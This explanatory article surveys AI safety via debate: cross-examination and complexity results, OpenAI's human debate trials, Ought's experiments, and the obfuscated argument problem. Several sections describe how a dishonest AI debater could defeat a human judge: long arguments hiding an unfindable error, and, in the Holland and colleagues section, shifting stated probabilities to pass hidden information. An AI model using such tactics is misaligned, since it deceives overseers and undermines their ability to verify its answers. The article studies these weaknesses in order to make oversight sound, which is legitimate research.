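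### From PSPACE to NEXP

Irving and colleagues had proved that debate between perfect players can solve every problem in PSPACE. According to Barnes and colleagues, cross-examination extends this result to NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps for a question of length n. The proof itself may be exponentially long. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and computer scientists believe it is larger.

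One problem in NEXP is to decide whether every point in a network of 2ⁿ points can be given one of three colours so that linked points always differ. A short program computes which points are linked. A proof that such a colouring exists is a list of 2ⁿ colours, far too long for a judge to read.

With cross-examination, the judge does not have to read the full list of colours. One debater claims that the points can be coloured so that linked points always have different colours. The opponent then asks two copies of that debater for the colours of two linked points, one point per copy. If the claim is false, every possible list gives some pair of linked points the same colour, and the opponent can show the judge that pair. If the copies are not all using the same list, the opponent can ask several of them about one point until two disagree. The opponent needs separate copies because a single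 debater would remember its first answer and could always name a different colour for the linked point.

Complexity theorists already knew of a similar gain from questioning people separately. A judge can solve the problems in PSPACE by questioning one all-powerful prover, and those in NEXP by questioning several such provers who cannot communicate with each other.

In their post, Barnes and colleagues work through only the case in which the copies have a usual answer for every bit. They put the proof in a separate document. One commenter found it hard to follow and asked for a statement of the theorem in standard terms.

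### What the result assumes

The argument assumes that the honest debater already knows what is in the complete record, since getting it by asking would take exponentially many questions. Both debaters are copies of the same model, so Barnes and colleagues assume that each knows everything the other knows. This includes how the other's copies would answer any question, or how likely each answer is if the copies would answer inconsistently.

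A commenter doubted that this follows, because two identical players given separate puzzles would each work on their own and would not know what the other had worked out. Someone suggested in reply that the debaters could share activations (the intermediate results of a model's computation) as well as weights, which in practice would mean consulting one model twice. The person who replied acknowledged that this was uncertain, but thought it less uncertain than whether anything of this kind would work.

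Like the PSPACE result, the NEXP result needs debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano say that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, one can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. These are conclusions with a short proof that a computer can check quickly using random choices. Cross-examination does not help locate an error that neither debater can find.

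Hubinger (2020) points out in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* that reaching a class such as NEXP means only that optimal play leads to the right answers, not that the judge could check them. One commenter argued that nobody can build a machine that plays optimally on such hard problems, so arguments about optimal play do not show that models trained in practice will be safe. Another replied that knowing what would happen at the optimum is still useful.

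Barnes and colleagues suspected that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the players use, at least one player would gain by switching. A debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies, and the opponent and those copies are all the same model.

The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose unless they play the same move, and they cannot agree on one in secret. If a team always plays rock, the other team will play paper. If each teammate chooses at random, they match only a third of the time. Models trained under these conditions might keep changing strategy.

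### Substitutes for copying a person

The team had to test its rules on people, whom it could not copy. It devised two substitutes, which Barnes and Christiano also describe.

One option is to go back to an earlier round. If a debater gives an answer that the opponent did not expect, the debate returns to the round that the question was about. The debater confirms how they will answer, and the debate continues from there, with the opponent free to make different moves. Once the debaters reach the end without going back, each has been able to predict every answer they wanted to use. This has the same effect as both committing to their answers at the start.

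This depends on good faith, because a debater who is about to lose could keep sending the debate back. In principle, the debate could take exponentially long. To avoid constant surprises, Barnes and Christiano advised debaters to tell each other in advance as much as possible about how they would answer.

The other substitute is a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate. Each side has two people, and one from each side leaves the room. The two who stay write notes about what they mean, which both can see but the judge cannot. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning to suit the current dispute. She asks a question, and Bob answers it. Bob's partner then comes in, reads the debate and notes only up to the original statement, and answers the same question. Alice's partner reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which answer came from Bob's partner.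 If the guess is right, Alice's team wins.

If Bob's meaning has not changed, the two answers should look alike, and the guess should be no better than chance. If he has been adjusting it, his answer should look more convenient than his partner's. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes, but Barnes and colleagues had not tested the method when they published it.

Commenters soon found ways to abuse it. A blind guess is right half the time, so a dishonest team with a 20 percent chance of convincing the judge could raise its chance of winning to 50 percent by making a baseless challenge, even if a wrong guess loses the debate. The rules also did not cover cases where the two answers were identical or differed only in style.

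A challenge also leaks information, because Alice's partner reads the whole debate. If the two partners might give conflicting answers, Alice can challenge Bob just to show her own partner how the debate has gone and which answer would help. If the rules allowed only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team could use it early to prevent the honest team from making one.

One commenter proposed leaving Alice's partner out. Alice would ask a yes-or-no question about an earlier round, Bob and his partner would both answer it, and Alice would win if they disagreed. The commenter recognized that Alice could then trap honest players with a question obscure enough that they might well disagree, such as a more sophisticated version of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. The question need not relate to the debate.

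Another commenter pointed out that Bob and his partner could agree to answer "yes" to everything and suggested randomly reversing the question for one of them. Yes-or-no questions may also fail to expose some evasions. A person can compare full answers instead, because they can tell that "dog" and "canine" mean the same thing.

### Copies of language models

These substitutes are unnecessary for language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that one can question an independent copy by running the same model without the earlier debate messages in its context.

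They also used copies to settle steps that have a random outcome. One debater states the probability of a "yes", say 75 percent. Each debater then asks a copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part, and the outcome is "yes" if it is at most 0.75. For example, 0.62 and 0.85 add up to 1.47, which leaves 0.47, so the outcome is "yes". Neither copy sees the other's number, so the result is random as long as at least one of them chooses at random.

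The opponent can stop the debate if they think the stated probability is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that excludes a study from a review of research on caffeine and learning, stating a 75 percent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the model wins if the share who find the flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

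In their 2026 work on how much a judge has to read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" for a protocol of writing out a computation and disputing one step, without any copies. Writing out the whole computation, when someone can do so, also prevents a debater from changing a state later.

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, identified a different weakness in the 2023 method. The judge tolerates small errors in the stated probabilities, so a debater can shift them slightly to give the judge information about an unrelated question while still winning honestly on the main one. The debater can convey very little in each round, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues proposed comparing the stated probabilities over several rounds to catch persistent deviations, which means more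 work for the judge.

### Questions from the judge

In many debate experiments, the judge can question the debaters, but this is not cross-examination in the OpenAI team's sense. In the reading-comprehension debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge could write up to 750 characters of questions and comments per turn. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges could question either of two GPT-4o debaters over three rounds. In both, the debater who answered had seen the debate so far and could choose whichever meaning was most useful at that point.

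The judge also has to know what to ask. A judge who does not realise that "the iceberg's displacement" has two meanings will not ask which one the debater intends. In cross-examination, the opponent, who understands the physics, asks the questions.

Michael and colleagues' analysis of judges' mistakes shows that it can be hard to get the truth out of an expert by questioning. In 52 percent of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant, though careful questioning worked in some other cases. The experiment did not include cross-examination, and it would have been a weak test of it anyway, because disputes over wording played a small part in the debates. Only 8 percent of the debates that judges got wrong depended on slight differences in meaning.

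## Testing the procedure with people: the experiments of 2019 and 2020

The rules for narrowing and cross-examination came out of trials in which people played the part of the AI systems. Language models could not yet hold a serious debate at the start of 2019, but Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers should not wait for models that could. Much of the uncertainty about debate concerned the judges, and researchers could already use two human debaters to test whether a human judge could tell which one was honest.

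Irving and Askell had already tried the procedure informally. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge did not. Both debaters could draw rectangles to show where they claimed to see an ear or a brick, and at the end each could reveal one pixel. The honest debater usually won, by pushing the liar into disagreements about smaller and smaller regions until one pixel could settle the matter. Irving and Askell did not rely on this result, because a judge could also expose the liar by asking both debaters to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. People find it hard to invent details quickly, but an AI system might find it easy.

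### Two debates about theoretical computer science

They also described informal debates at OpenAI between experts in theoretical computer science, with laypeople as judges. One debate was about whether P and BPP are probably equal, meaning that any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time by making random choices can also be solved in polynomial time without them. The judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the mistake.

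In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of inputs makes a logic circuit output "true". The liar said a known algorithm does this in about N² steps for a circuit with N inputs. The honest debater said the number of steps very probably grows exponentially with N. Each debater could quote one sentence from Wikipedia.

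The debaters narrowed the dispute, though no rule required it. They first agreed to discuss the liar's algorithm and leave aside a proof that no algorithm of a certain kind can be fast. Later the judge said that a lot of the discussion was "over my head" and suggested agreeing on a simple claim to focus on. By the end they were arguing about one calculation.

A quantum state assigns each possible outcome a number called an amplitude, and the squares of the amplitudes must add up to 1. The liar said that one step of the algorithm moves a small amount from one amplitude to another. The honest debater objected that the squares would no longer add up to 1. For example, if the amplitudes are 0.1 and about 0.995, moving 0.001 from the larger to the smaller makes the squares add up to about 0.998. The debate reached its word limit soon afterwards. All the judges picked the honest debater, including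 several who had only read the transcript.

Irving and Askell warned readers not to treat the transcript as data. The transcript also gives a reason to doubt that the judges checked the final step. The honest debater's formula adds the small amount to both amplitudes, but it should subtract that amount from one of them. With that correction, the squares add up to about 1.002, so the objection still holds, but the liar did not point out the mistake. The judges may have decided on other grounds, such as the liar's reluctance to write out the algorithm exactly.

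### From crowdworkers to a 90 percent target

OpenAI's Reflection-Humans team began a longer series of trials in the third quarter of 2019. Barnes and colleagues first planned to show transcripts of free-text debates to many workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They would compare the workers' accuracy with that of judges who had seen only the question and, as a harder baseline, with the judges' accuracy after reading a single explanation supporting either the correct answer or a wrong one.

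The harder baseline was a simple form of consultancy. If debate had beaten it, that would have shown that two debaters help a judge more than one expert does. But the debates had no rules for narrowing, so they could not test whether narrowing helps.

The plan had problems because the workers tried to finish as fast as possible, even when the team screened for able ones. The team also suspected that judges needed to be able to talk to the debaters. It switched to more capable judges who could, but they were still unreliable after about an hour.

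Barnes and colleagues then changed what they were trying to measure. They wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, because a small statistical gain over a baseline would not be enough for training AI systems, which would search for any dishonest strategy that worked. Their new target was for judges to identify the correct answer more than 90 percent of the time, taking at most 10 minutes to read the debate and decide. Participants also had to feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage.

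A team can check such a target quickly. Judges who guess between two answers would get 18 or more debates right in only about one of every 5,000 sets of 20, so 20 debates are enough to distinguish a format that works well from one that does not work at all. The team could then change the rules and try again.

The team did most of this work without outside debaters or judges, because the rules still had many faults that were easy to find. The researchers ran debates, and when one failed, they tried to describe the problem precisely and wrote a rule to deal with it. In at least one debate, Barnes played both sides. If the debates began to work reliably, the team planned to use harder questions, run more debates, and offer a bounty to anyone who could break the rules. If a dishonest strategy kept winning and no rule could stop it, the team would have counted that as evidence that human judges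 could not supervise AI systems in this way, at least on some kinds of question.

The researchers who wrote the rules also ran the trials and decided which failures mattered. This was reasonable for developing the rules, but it gave poor evidence of how well they worked. When Filan asked about the work on AXRP in 2021, Barnes said that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" and described it as fiddling around with people who pretended to be the models.

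### Choosing questions that judges get wrong

The team had tried reading-comprehension questions but moved to physics because it wanted the judge to face unfamiliar and confusing concepts. Most of its questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems like the iceberg one, on topics from mechanics to relativity.

A good question had to be hard for an attentive judge but not for the debaters. If judges could find the answer unaided, the debate would add nothing. If a single insight settled the question, the honest debater would win without having to connect several lines of reasoning. The experimenters also had to understand the problem well enough to see which claims were false and how the claims supported one another.

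The team added two further requirements after some questions failed. One question was about the odd behaviour of a slinky, a loose coiled spring. Videos showed what it did, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation of why. A debater who knows an answer only from a video has no derivation for the opponent to attack, so the team looked for questions that debaters could answer by understanding the problem. Other questions turned out to have more than one defensible answer, which the team noticed while building the dishonest case, when the supposedly wrong answer began to look reasonable.

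Barnes and colleagues described their ideal question as the easiest one on which debate ought to work but does not. Such questions help find faults in the rules but are less useful for estimating accuracy, because judges would probably do better on a random sample of questions of similar difficulty.

### What the team tested on mathematics

The researchers also avoided questions that needed much formal mathematics. They were confident that debate would work on such questions, and cited the proofs in the 2018 debate proposal as support. Those proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so they do not show that two human mathematicians could narrow a dispute over a long proof to the faulty step. The team used mathematical cases, such as counting the primes up to 20, to illustrate the rules, and did not report trying them on judges.

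The team came closest to a trial with its 2020 question set. Barnes wrote that the set was mostly harder problems from the first few sections of *Thinking Physics*, with a few puzzles and paradoxes from probability and statistics. The team did not publish separate results for the probability and statistics questions. Apart from the two informal debates on computer science, no other human debates on mathematical questions appear to have been published in these years.

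Even the computer science debates did not test a complete derivation, because nobody has proved how fast quantum computers can solve satisfiability or whether P equals BPP. The debaters agreed privately on the likely answers, and each case relied partly on what experts believe.

### Finding judges and settling what a question means

In 2020 the team went back to using online workers as judges, recruiting some of them through the service Positly. Many judged poorly, and Barnes and Christiano thought inattention and weak reasoning were at least partly to blame. They wrote a short screening test of attentiveness and critical reasoning, and a physics quiz much easier than the debate questions. Judges had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one of the physics questions wrong.

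The second condition excluded people who might already know the answer. Without it, judges could have scored well just because they were good at physics. But a person can miss one easy question and still understand the subject of a particular debate, so the team would also have needed to measure how often its judges found the answer without help.

The physics problems could also be ambiguous. If it was unclear whether to ignore friction, for example, the debaters might argue about the wording. Barnes and Christiano regarded such arguments as mostly a by-product of the experiment and did not want them to decide debates, so they appointed a "question-definer", someone with about as much physics knowledge as the judge, to settle what the question meant.

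Debaters could ask the question-definer about the wording. The question-definer saw only their questions, not the debate or the answer to the problem, but could read other problems from the same set to learn which simplifications they usually made. These limits kept the ruling independent of either side's case. However, having someone to rule on the wording removed a difficulty that real uses of debate would have. People who ask an AI system for advice often leave out important assumptions, and may not have anyone to settle them.

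### Inviting outsiders to lie

By August 2020, Barnes thought the rules were ready for outsiders to attack. She expected the person with the better answer to win if they understood why it was better and had practised the honest side a little. She advertised for people to take the dishonest side against OpenAI's trained honest debaters.

The advertisement asked for people who were good at physics and "very good at argumentation and deception". Barnes also wanted them to believe that some dishonest strategy should win, and to try hard to win each debate while cooperating with the team on the rules of the experiment. She planned to begin with a few people because she expected them to find faults in the setup that were unrelated to debate. If the rules worked, the team might bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

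Irving and Askell had warned that in an experiment with randomly chosen debaters, honesty might win only because the liars had not practised. Domain experts might be especially poor liars because they are trained to tell the truth. OpenAI planned to pay honest debaters $30 an hour for at least five hours a week over two months or more, but its first call for dishonest debaters offered no pay. A win for honesty might therefore have reflected more practice. Researchers at New York University later addressed this problem in their reading-comprehension debates by hiring half of the university's debate team, as one of them recalls in *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

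OpenAI did not publish a win rate for the outside debaters. The December 2020 update described the strategy that had ended the team's optimism. In this strategy, the dishonest debater makes a long argument containing an error that neither side can find.

### Reported improvements, without accuracy figures

Barnes and Christiano presented explicit rounds, cross-examination and paying to choose the next dispute as solutions to evasion, ambiguity and looping. On AXRP, Barnes said ambiguity and the failure to focus on the right point were among the problems that "we think we just fixed" by changing the rules.

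These judgements came from people who had watched many debates and knew the correct answers, so they deserve some weight. They are most convincing about evasion, because when the rules force both sides to name a claim and an objection, anyone can see whether a debater has avoided the question. It is harder to see whether a judge has become more likely to choose the right answer. A judge might understand the last question and still get it wrong, or might choose the honest debater because of an impression formed in an earlier round.

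Neither the team's first writeup nor the December update reports how many structured debates the team ran, what percentage of them judges decided correctly, or whether any version of the rules reached the 90 percent target. The evidence for the failures is also limited. Barnes told Filan that the team had not firmly shown by experiment that dishonest debaters could reliably win with arguments too long to check. The researchers had written some such arguments, reviewed them, and concluded that a practised debater could produce more.

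### Judging one step without the rest

For narrowing to work, judges must also decide a small step correctly without having studied the whole argument. In a closely related test, Ought, a research non-profit, examined whether a group could evaluate a long argument if each person saw only a small part.

*What we do and why* (2019) describes earlier trials that used album reviews from the music website Pitchfork. An honest expert and a malicious one, who had both read the whole review, each gave an answer, and a judge who could read at most 650 characters had to choose between them. The judge could ask up to six questions. Both experts answered each question, and a new judge, who could ask further questions, chose between their answers in the same way.

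The work grew too large to finish. In one extreme case, 22 people completed 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions over more than two months, but no one had chosen an answer to the original question. Ought then had the experts follow only one path and accept each other's answers everywhere else. Debate also saves labour by following only one path. Barnes explained on AXRP that testing a full tree of 30 questions takes 30 people, so that none has the whole context, while a debate takes two debaters and a judge. Ought had not yet shown that its method worked reliably.

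*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Saunders, Rachbach and colleagues, January 2020) used a simpler design. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 percent likely to be true, or at least 90 percent likely to be false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from sub-claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

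The judges had not read the review. Each saw one step at a time and estimated the probability that it held. Some saw the main claim and its sub-claims, and said how likely the main claim was if all the sub-claims were true. Others saw one sub-claim with the quotations for and against it. At least four people assessed each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

Ought made three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the main claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the arguments had a layer of sub-claims between the main claim and the quotations, and averaged 4.2 steps. Of the 51 arguments in the study, 49 had enough judgements at every step. These 49 received 2,722 judgements.

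When the judges saw only the claims, they could not tell the true ones from the false ones. Their median estimate was 50 percent for both, and when they had to choose between "true" and "false", they got 20 of the 51 claims right. Ought then looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims at each depth while keeping at least 80 percent of the accepted claims true.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
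|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Claims classified correctly | 55% | 65% | 69% |

At depth 2, the method rejected almost all the false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Its overall accuracy of 69 percent is modest, since rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time.

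These figures count whole arguments, so they do not measure how often judges rejected a sound step. If every step in the arguments for true claims was sound and had the same independent chance of rejection, a chance of roughly 19 percent would produce these results. The true rate of mistaken rejections was probably lower, because some of the experts' arguments contained bad steps.

A 19 percent error rate would do less damage in a debate, because the judge decides only one step. The honest debater would lose about 19 percent of debates, whereas Ought's method rejected 58 percent of true claims. But a dishonest debater who can influence which step is judged will look for one that judges are especially likely to get wrong.

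The result also depended heavily on how Ought combined the judgements. Judges disagreed widely about the same step and tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average estimate was above 50 percent, even when the expert thought the claim was false. The best setting at depth 2 therefore used close to the lowest estimate for each step and passed the step if that estimate was above 23 percent. This nearly gave the most sceptical judge a veto. When Ought used the median estimate and a threshold of 75 percent, accuracy fell to 55 percent.

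### Why judges misread isolated steps

Ought examined the mistakes under one of the less favourable settings, in which the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones. For eight of the nine false claims, judges had not noticed that necessary evidence was missing. In one argument, the expert claimed that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history, and no sub-claim linked the excitement to the politics.

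The second expert could not say this, because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals. OpenAI's rules would have let a debater object to the argument's structure in plain words, so this mistake is weak evidence about debate.

Another false claim, that a film featured a group of high-school activists, was harder to refute briefly. The supporting quotations showed the reviewer calling the characters "kids" and "brats", by which he or she meant immature adults. Several remarks across the review made this clear, including one that a character had graduated from college, but no short quotation did. The judge had difficulty here because he or she saw the step without its context.

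The same difficulty affected the true claims. For six of the 12 that the method rejected, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. A reviewer can show over two paragraphs that a film is avant-garde without using the word, but a few short extracts will not show it as well. The experts' mistakes contributed to eight of the 12 rejections. Ought thought that deeper arguments might help with indirect evidence and that better checks might help with the experts' mistakes.

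Interpreting a review depends more on context than checking a derivation does. A judge needs the rest of the review to tell whether "brats" means teenagers, but can see that 15 + 6 = 22 is wrong without reading what comes before it. Physics is somewhere in between, as the shifting meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" showed. OpenAI's judges also had an easier task than Ought's because they could look back at earlier rounds for context. Ought suggested starting again with something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

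It listed other limits. Its own employees, who knew what the experiment was for, wrote the claims to suit depth-2 arguments. The researchers chose the settings after seeing the data and slightly changed the judges' instructions along the way. Some participants judged several steps of the same argument, which gave them context they were not meant to have.

### The missing comparison

Ought's depth-1 and depth-2 results come closest to measuring the value of breaking an argument down further. Depth 2 led to the acceptance of one more true claim and one fewer false claim, but Ought did not regard this as showing a difference. The comparison was also not quite fair, because some depth-2 judges could read up to 600 characters, while depth-1 judges could read 400. It tested only the breakdown, since judges assessed every step and no opponent led them to a disputed one.

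OpenAI ran debates both before and after it introduced rules for narrowing, but did not compare them under equal conditions. By the time it gave judges five minutes to decide the last round, it had also changed how it chose judges and given its honest debaters more training. Even a sharp rise in judges' accuracy could have come from any of these changes.

A direct test would randomly assign each debate to free text or to narrowing, with similar judges, the same questions and the same reading time in both. The debaters would need equal practice in both formats. A third group of judges could hear a single expert, which would show how much of any gain came from having an opponent.

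Before the OpenAI trials began, Irving and Askell had given a reason to prefer this kind of comparison. They doubted that a success rate measured with human debaters would carry over to advanced AI systems, but thought a finding that one debate format was reliably better than another was more likely to. Such a finding takes more work than checking a 90 percent target. A study would need about 200 debates in each format to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in judges' accuracy from 80 to 90 percent at the usual significance level.

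## Recognising a derivation too long to narrow

Halving and paying to choose the next dispute both require the honest debater to know where the error is. During the 2019 trials, Barnes saw a case in which the honest debater was fairly sure that a conclusion was wrong but could not identify the faulty step.

### The water-pipe debate

Barnes argued both sides of a debate about whether water squirts farther from one of two pipes than from the other. She believed that without friction or other energy losses, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. A correct argument for a difference would therefore have to involve energy loss.

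The dishonest debater could instead argue from Bernoulli's principle: a fluid that loses no energy and stays at the same height has lower pressure where it flows faster. This seemed to show that the water in one pipe had higher pressure than the water in the other, and should therefore squirt farther.

This argument assumes no energy loss, so Barnes's other reasoning implied that its conclusion was false. But as the honest debater, she could not point to the flaw. Under the team's rules, as Barnes and colleagues describe them, an argument counts as correct unless the opponent can show a flaw.

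A judge who compared the two arguments as wholes might have preferred the simpler one, about perpetual motion. But the team designed its rules to spare judges such comparisons, so narrowing could leave the judge worse off here than free text would. Once the debate moves into the Bernoulli argument, the judge has to decide one of its sub-claims, and the honest debater does not know which one to attack.

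In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano named the obfuscated argument problem. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion whose error neither debater can locate, because it has too many steps to search and only a few are wrong. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that honest play might sometimes require an infeasible amount of computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people could often construct such arguments in ordinary English, about ordinary physics, and make them look much like honest ones.

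### Hiding one false statement among four

Barnes and Christiano showed how this works with a construction in formal logic. Suppose the dishonest debater has to defend a false statement, F. They choose another statement, A, that seems to both debaters as likely to be true as false, and make two sub-claims:

A

A ⇒ F

"A ⇒ F" means "if A, then F", which in logic is false only when A is true and F is false. A and "A ⇒ F" together prove F, so the honest debater cannot object to the structure of the argument. But F is false, so one of these two sub-claims must be false. The false one is "A ⇒ F" if A is true, and A itself otherwise. Each has a 50 percent chance of being false.

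If the opponent disputes A, the dishonest debater supports it with the help of another uncertain statement, B:

B ⇒ A

(B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

If the opponent disputes "A ⇒ F", the dishonest debater does the same with an uncertain statement, C:

C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

(C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Each pair again proves the statement that it supports. The argument now has four leaves, and exactly one of them is false:

| Case | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
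|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false, B true | **False** | True | True | True |
| A false, B false | True | **False** | True | True |
| A true, C true | True | True | **False** | True |
| A true, C false | True | True | True | **False** |

In the top row, for example, "B ⇒ A" goes from a true statement to a false one, so it is false. The next leaf starts from that false statement, so it is true. Because A is false, "A ⇒ F" is true, and so are both leaves that end in it. If A, B and C are independent and each has a 50 percent chance of being true, each row has a probability of 1/4. The honest debater knows that one leaf is false but has no reason to suspect any leaf more than another.

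### Splitting ten times

The dishonest debater can split any disputed statement S into two sub-claims, "B ⇒ S" and "(B ⇒ S) ⇒ S", where B is a new uncertain statement. If S is true, both sub-claims are true. If S is false, exactly one of them is false, so splitting never adds a second false statement. The false one is "B ⇒ S" if B is true, and "(B ⇒ S) ⇒ S" if B is false.

After k rounds of splitting, there are 2ᵏ possible final sub-claims, each with a 1/2ᵏ probability of being the false one. With k = 10, each of the 1,024 sub-claims is about 99.9 percent likely to be true. An honest debater who has to guess in every round will reach the false one about once in 1,024 debates. In the others, the judge correctly finds that the final sub-claim is true and gives the win to the dishonest debater, so a more careful judge would do no better.

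Doubling the length of a derivation adds only one round for a challenger who knows every intermediate result, but it halves the chance of success for one who is guessing. The dishonest debater's work hardly increases, because the debate follows only one path. They invent one uncertain statement in each of ten rounds and never have to write out the other leaves.

Deducting points from debaters for choosing the next dispute does not help. Suppose again that each choice loses a debater 2 points and winning earns 100. An honest debater who chose in all ten rounds would lose 20 points for a 1-in-1,024 chance of winning, which is worth about a tenth of a point. A sensible honest debater would therefore decline to choose, and would behave just like a dishonest debater who has found nothing wrong with a sound argument.

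### Obfuscated arguments in plain English

Barnes and Christiano also gave a recipe for ordinary language, since people debating a topic like icebergs wouldn't say "(B ⇒ A) ⇒ A". The debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The sub-claim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support the answer. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeats the procedure for whichever part the opponent disputes.

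The opponent can dispute the sub-claim, which may be true, or dispute the implication, which means letting the debater assume a sub-claim that may be false. After many rounds, the debater is either defending a true statement or has assumed so many false ones that it is easy to argue for another false one. The debater never needs to know which has happened, or whether the original answer was right.

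As far as the researchers could tell, they could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branching points, it was unclear which side contained the mistake, and there seemed to be no easy way to find it except to check every step. One commenter noticed that the honest debater in the ball example had spread their doubt equally over the parts of the argument, which is what someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have done.

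The problem also occurs in free-text debates. The researchers also published some of these in which a debater used similar tactics, but it was less clear how much the tactics helped, because a dishonest debater has many other ways to mislead in free text. The rules for narrowing made those other ways harder to use, but they do not help an honest debater who does not know where the error is.

### The factors of RSA-2048

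Some mathematical arguments of this kind have errors that are known to be hard to find. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that is the product of two large secret primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is composite, meaning it has smaller factors, without finding those factors.

Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. The honest debater runs a test showing that it does, and proves that the test is reliable. The proof consists of a preliminary result, L, and an argument that if L is true, the test always identifies composite numbers correctly. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than some number X and none larger, choosing X so that the two claims seem about equally likely.

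The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. Someone who could always tell could keep dividing the range until they found a factor. This would take only about a thousand answers, so it would be a practical way to factor a number that nobody is known to have factored.

The dishonest debater can answer in the same way, by saying that the proof of the test's reliability must contain a mistake, but that they don't know where. If both arguments keep branching, the judge ends up in nearly the same position with either. One debater is certain of some small claim, and the other says it is very probably true but might be false. Such claims are always true in the honest argument, but almost all of them are true in the dishonest one too.

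Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would be a problem in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. If the opponent cannot find a mistake in the proof, that is evidence that the proof is correct, whereas failing to find a factor is hardly evidence that there is none. Barnes added, when discussing the example with Filan in 2021, that the proof is fairly short. But proofs are not always so easy to check, and mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect ones for years.

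The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes a version with many sub-claims. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains a factor. At most two of these claims are false, but the opponent may have to check every interval to find them. The post traces the problem to recursion. If a debater has to write out every step in a form that a person can judge, the opponent can check them all. Recursion lets a debater rely on statements that they will justify later, which can include statements that neither debater can settle.

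The same thing can happen whenever someone proves that an object exists without producing one. Barnes and colleagues consider whether any string of 0s and 1s has a certain property. The honest debater has a general argument that such a string exists but does not know what it is. The dishonest debater divides the possible strings into two groups and says that neither contains one with the property. If exactly one string of length 100 has the property, an honest debater who chooses at random has a 1-in-2¹⁰⁰ chance of finding it.

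### Counting errors that vanish

An error can also become too small to catch as the debate narrows. In the 2018 proposal's example of counting primes, Bob always knows which of Alice's two counts is false. Barnes and colleagues changed the example so that the debaters can count exactly only over short intervals. For longer intervals, the debaters have a rule of thumb whose estimates are right on average, and they also know the correct total for the whole range.

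The dishonest debater claims a total that is too high by k. They estimate the count for each half, then raise both estimates equally until they sum to the claimed total. On average, each half is then too high by k/2. The honest debater has only the same rule of thumb, so they cannot tell which half contains more of the error and have to pick one at random.

Suppose the range contains 1,024 short intervals, the claimed total is too high by 8, and the estimates are otherwise accurate. After three rounds, 128 intervals remain, and the claim about them is too high by 1. Each of the next seven rounds has a 50 percent chance of losing that single error, so the debate ends on a false count about once in 128 times. In the other 127, the debaters count the last interval exactly and find that the dishonest debater was right about it.

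The honest debater can guess for about log₂ k rounds, three in this case, and still have a fair chance of reaching an error. In a debate with many more rounds, they probably won't reach one.

### Why the judge cannot reject every long argument

Judges could protect themselves from obfuscated arguments by rejecting any long argument that fails if a single step is wrong, but they would also reject many honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano published parts of two honest arguments from their physics debates for comparison. The one about a problem called "Switch" already had around 30 sub-claims with less than half of the argument written out. The one about three icebergs had more than 20, although only one branch had reached a leaf.

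The debaters also disagreed very little about individual leaves, with the largest gap being between roughly 100 percent and 96 percent. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have to be at least 99 percent confident in a leaf, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable. Ought's judges probably fell well short of this, since they may have rejected as many as 19 percent of the sound steps they saw.

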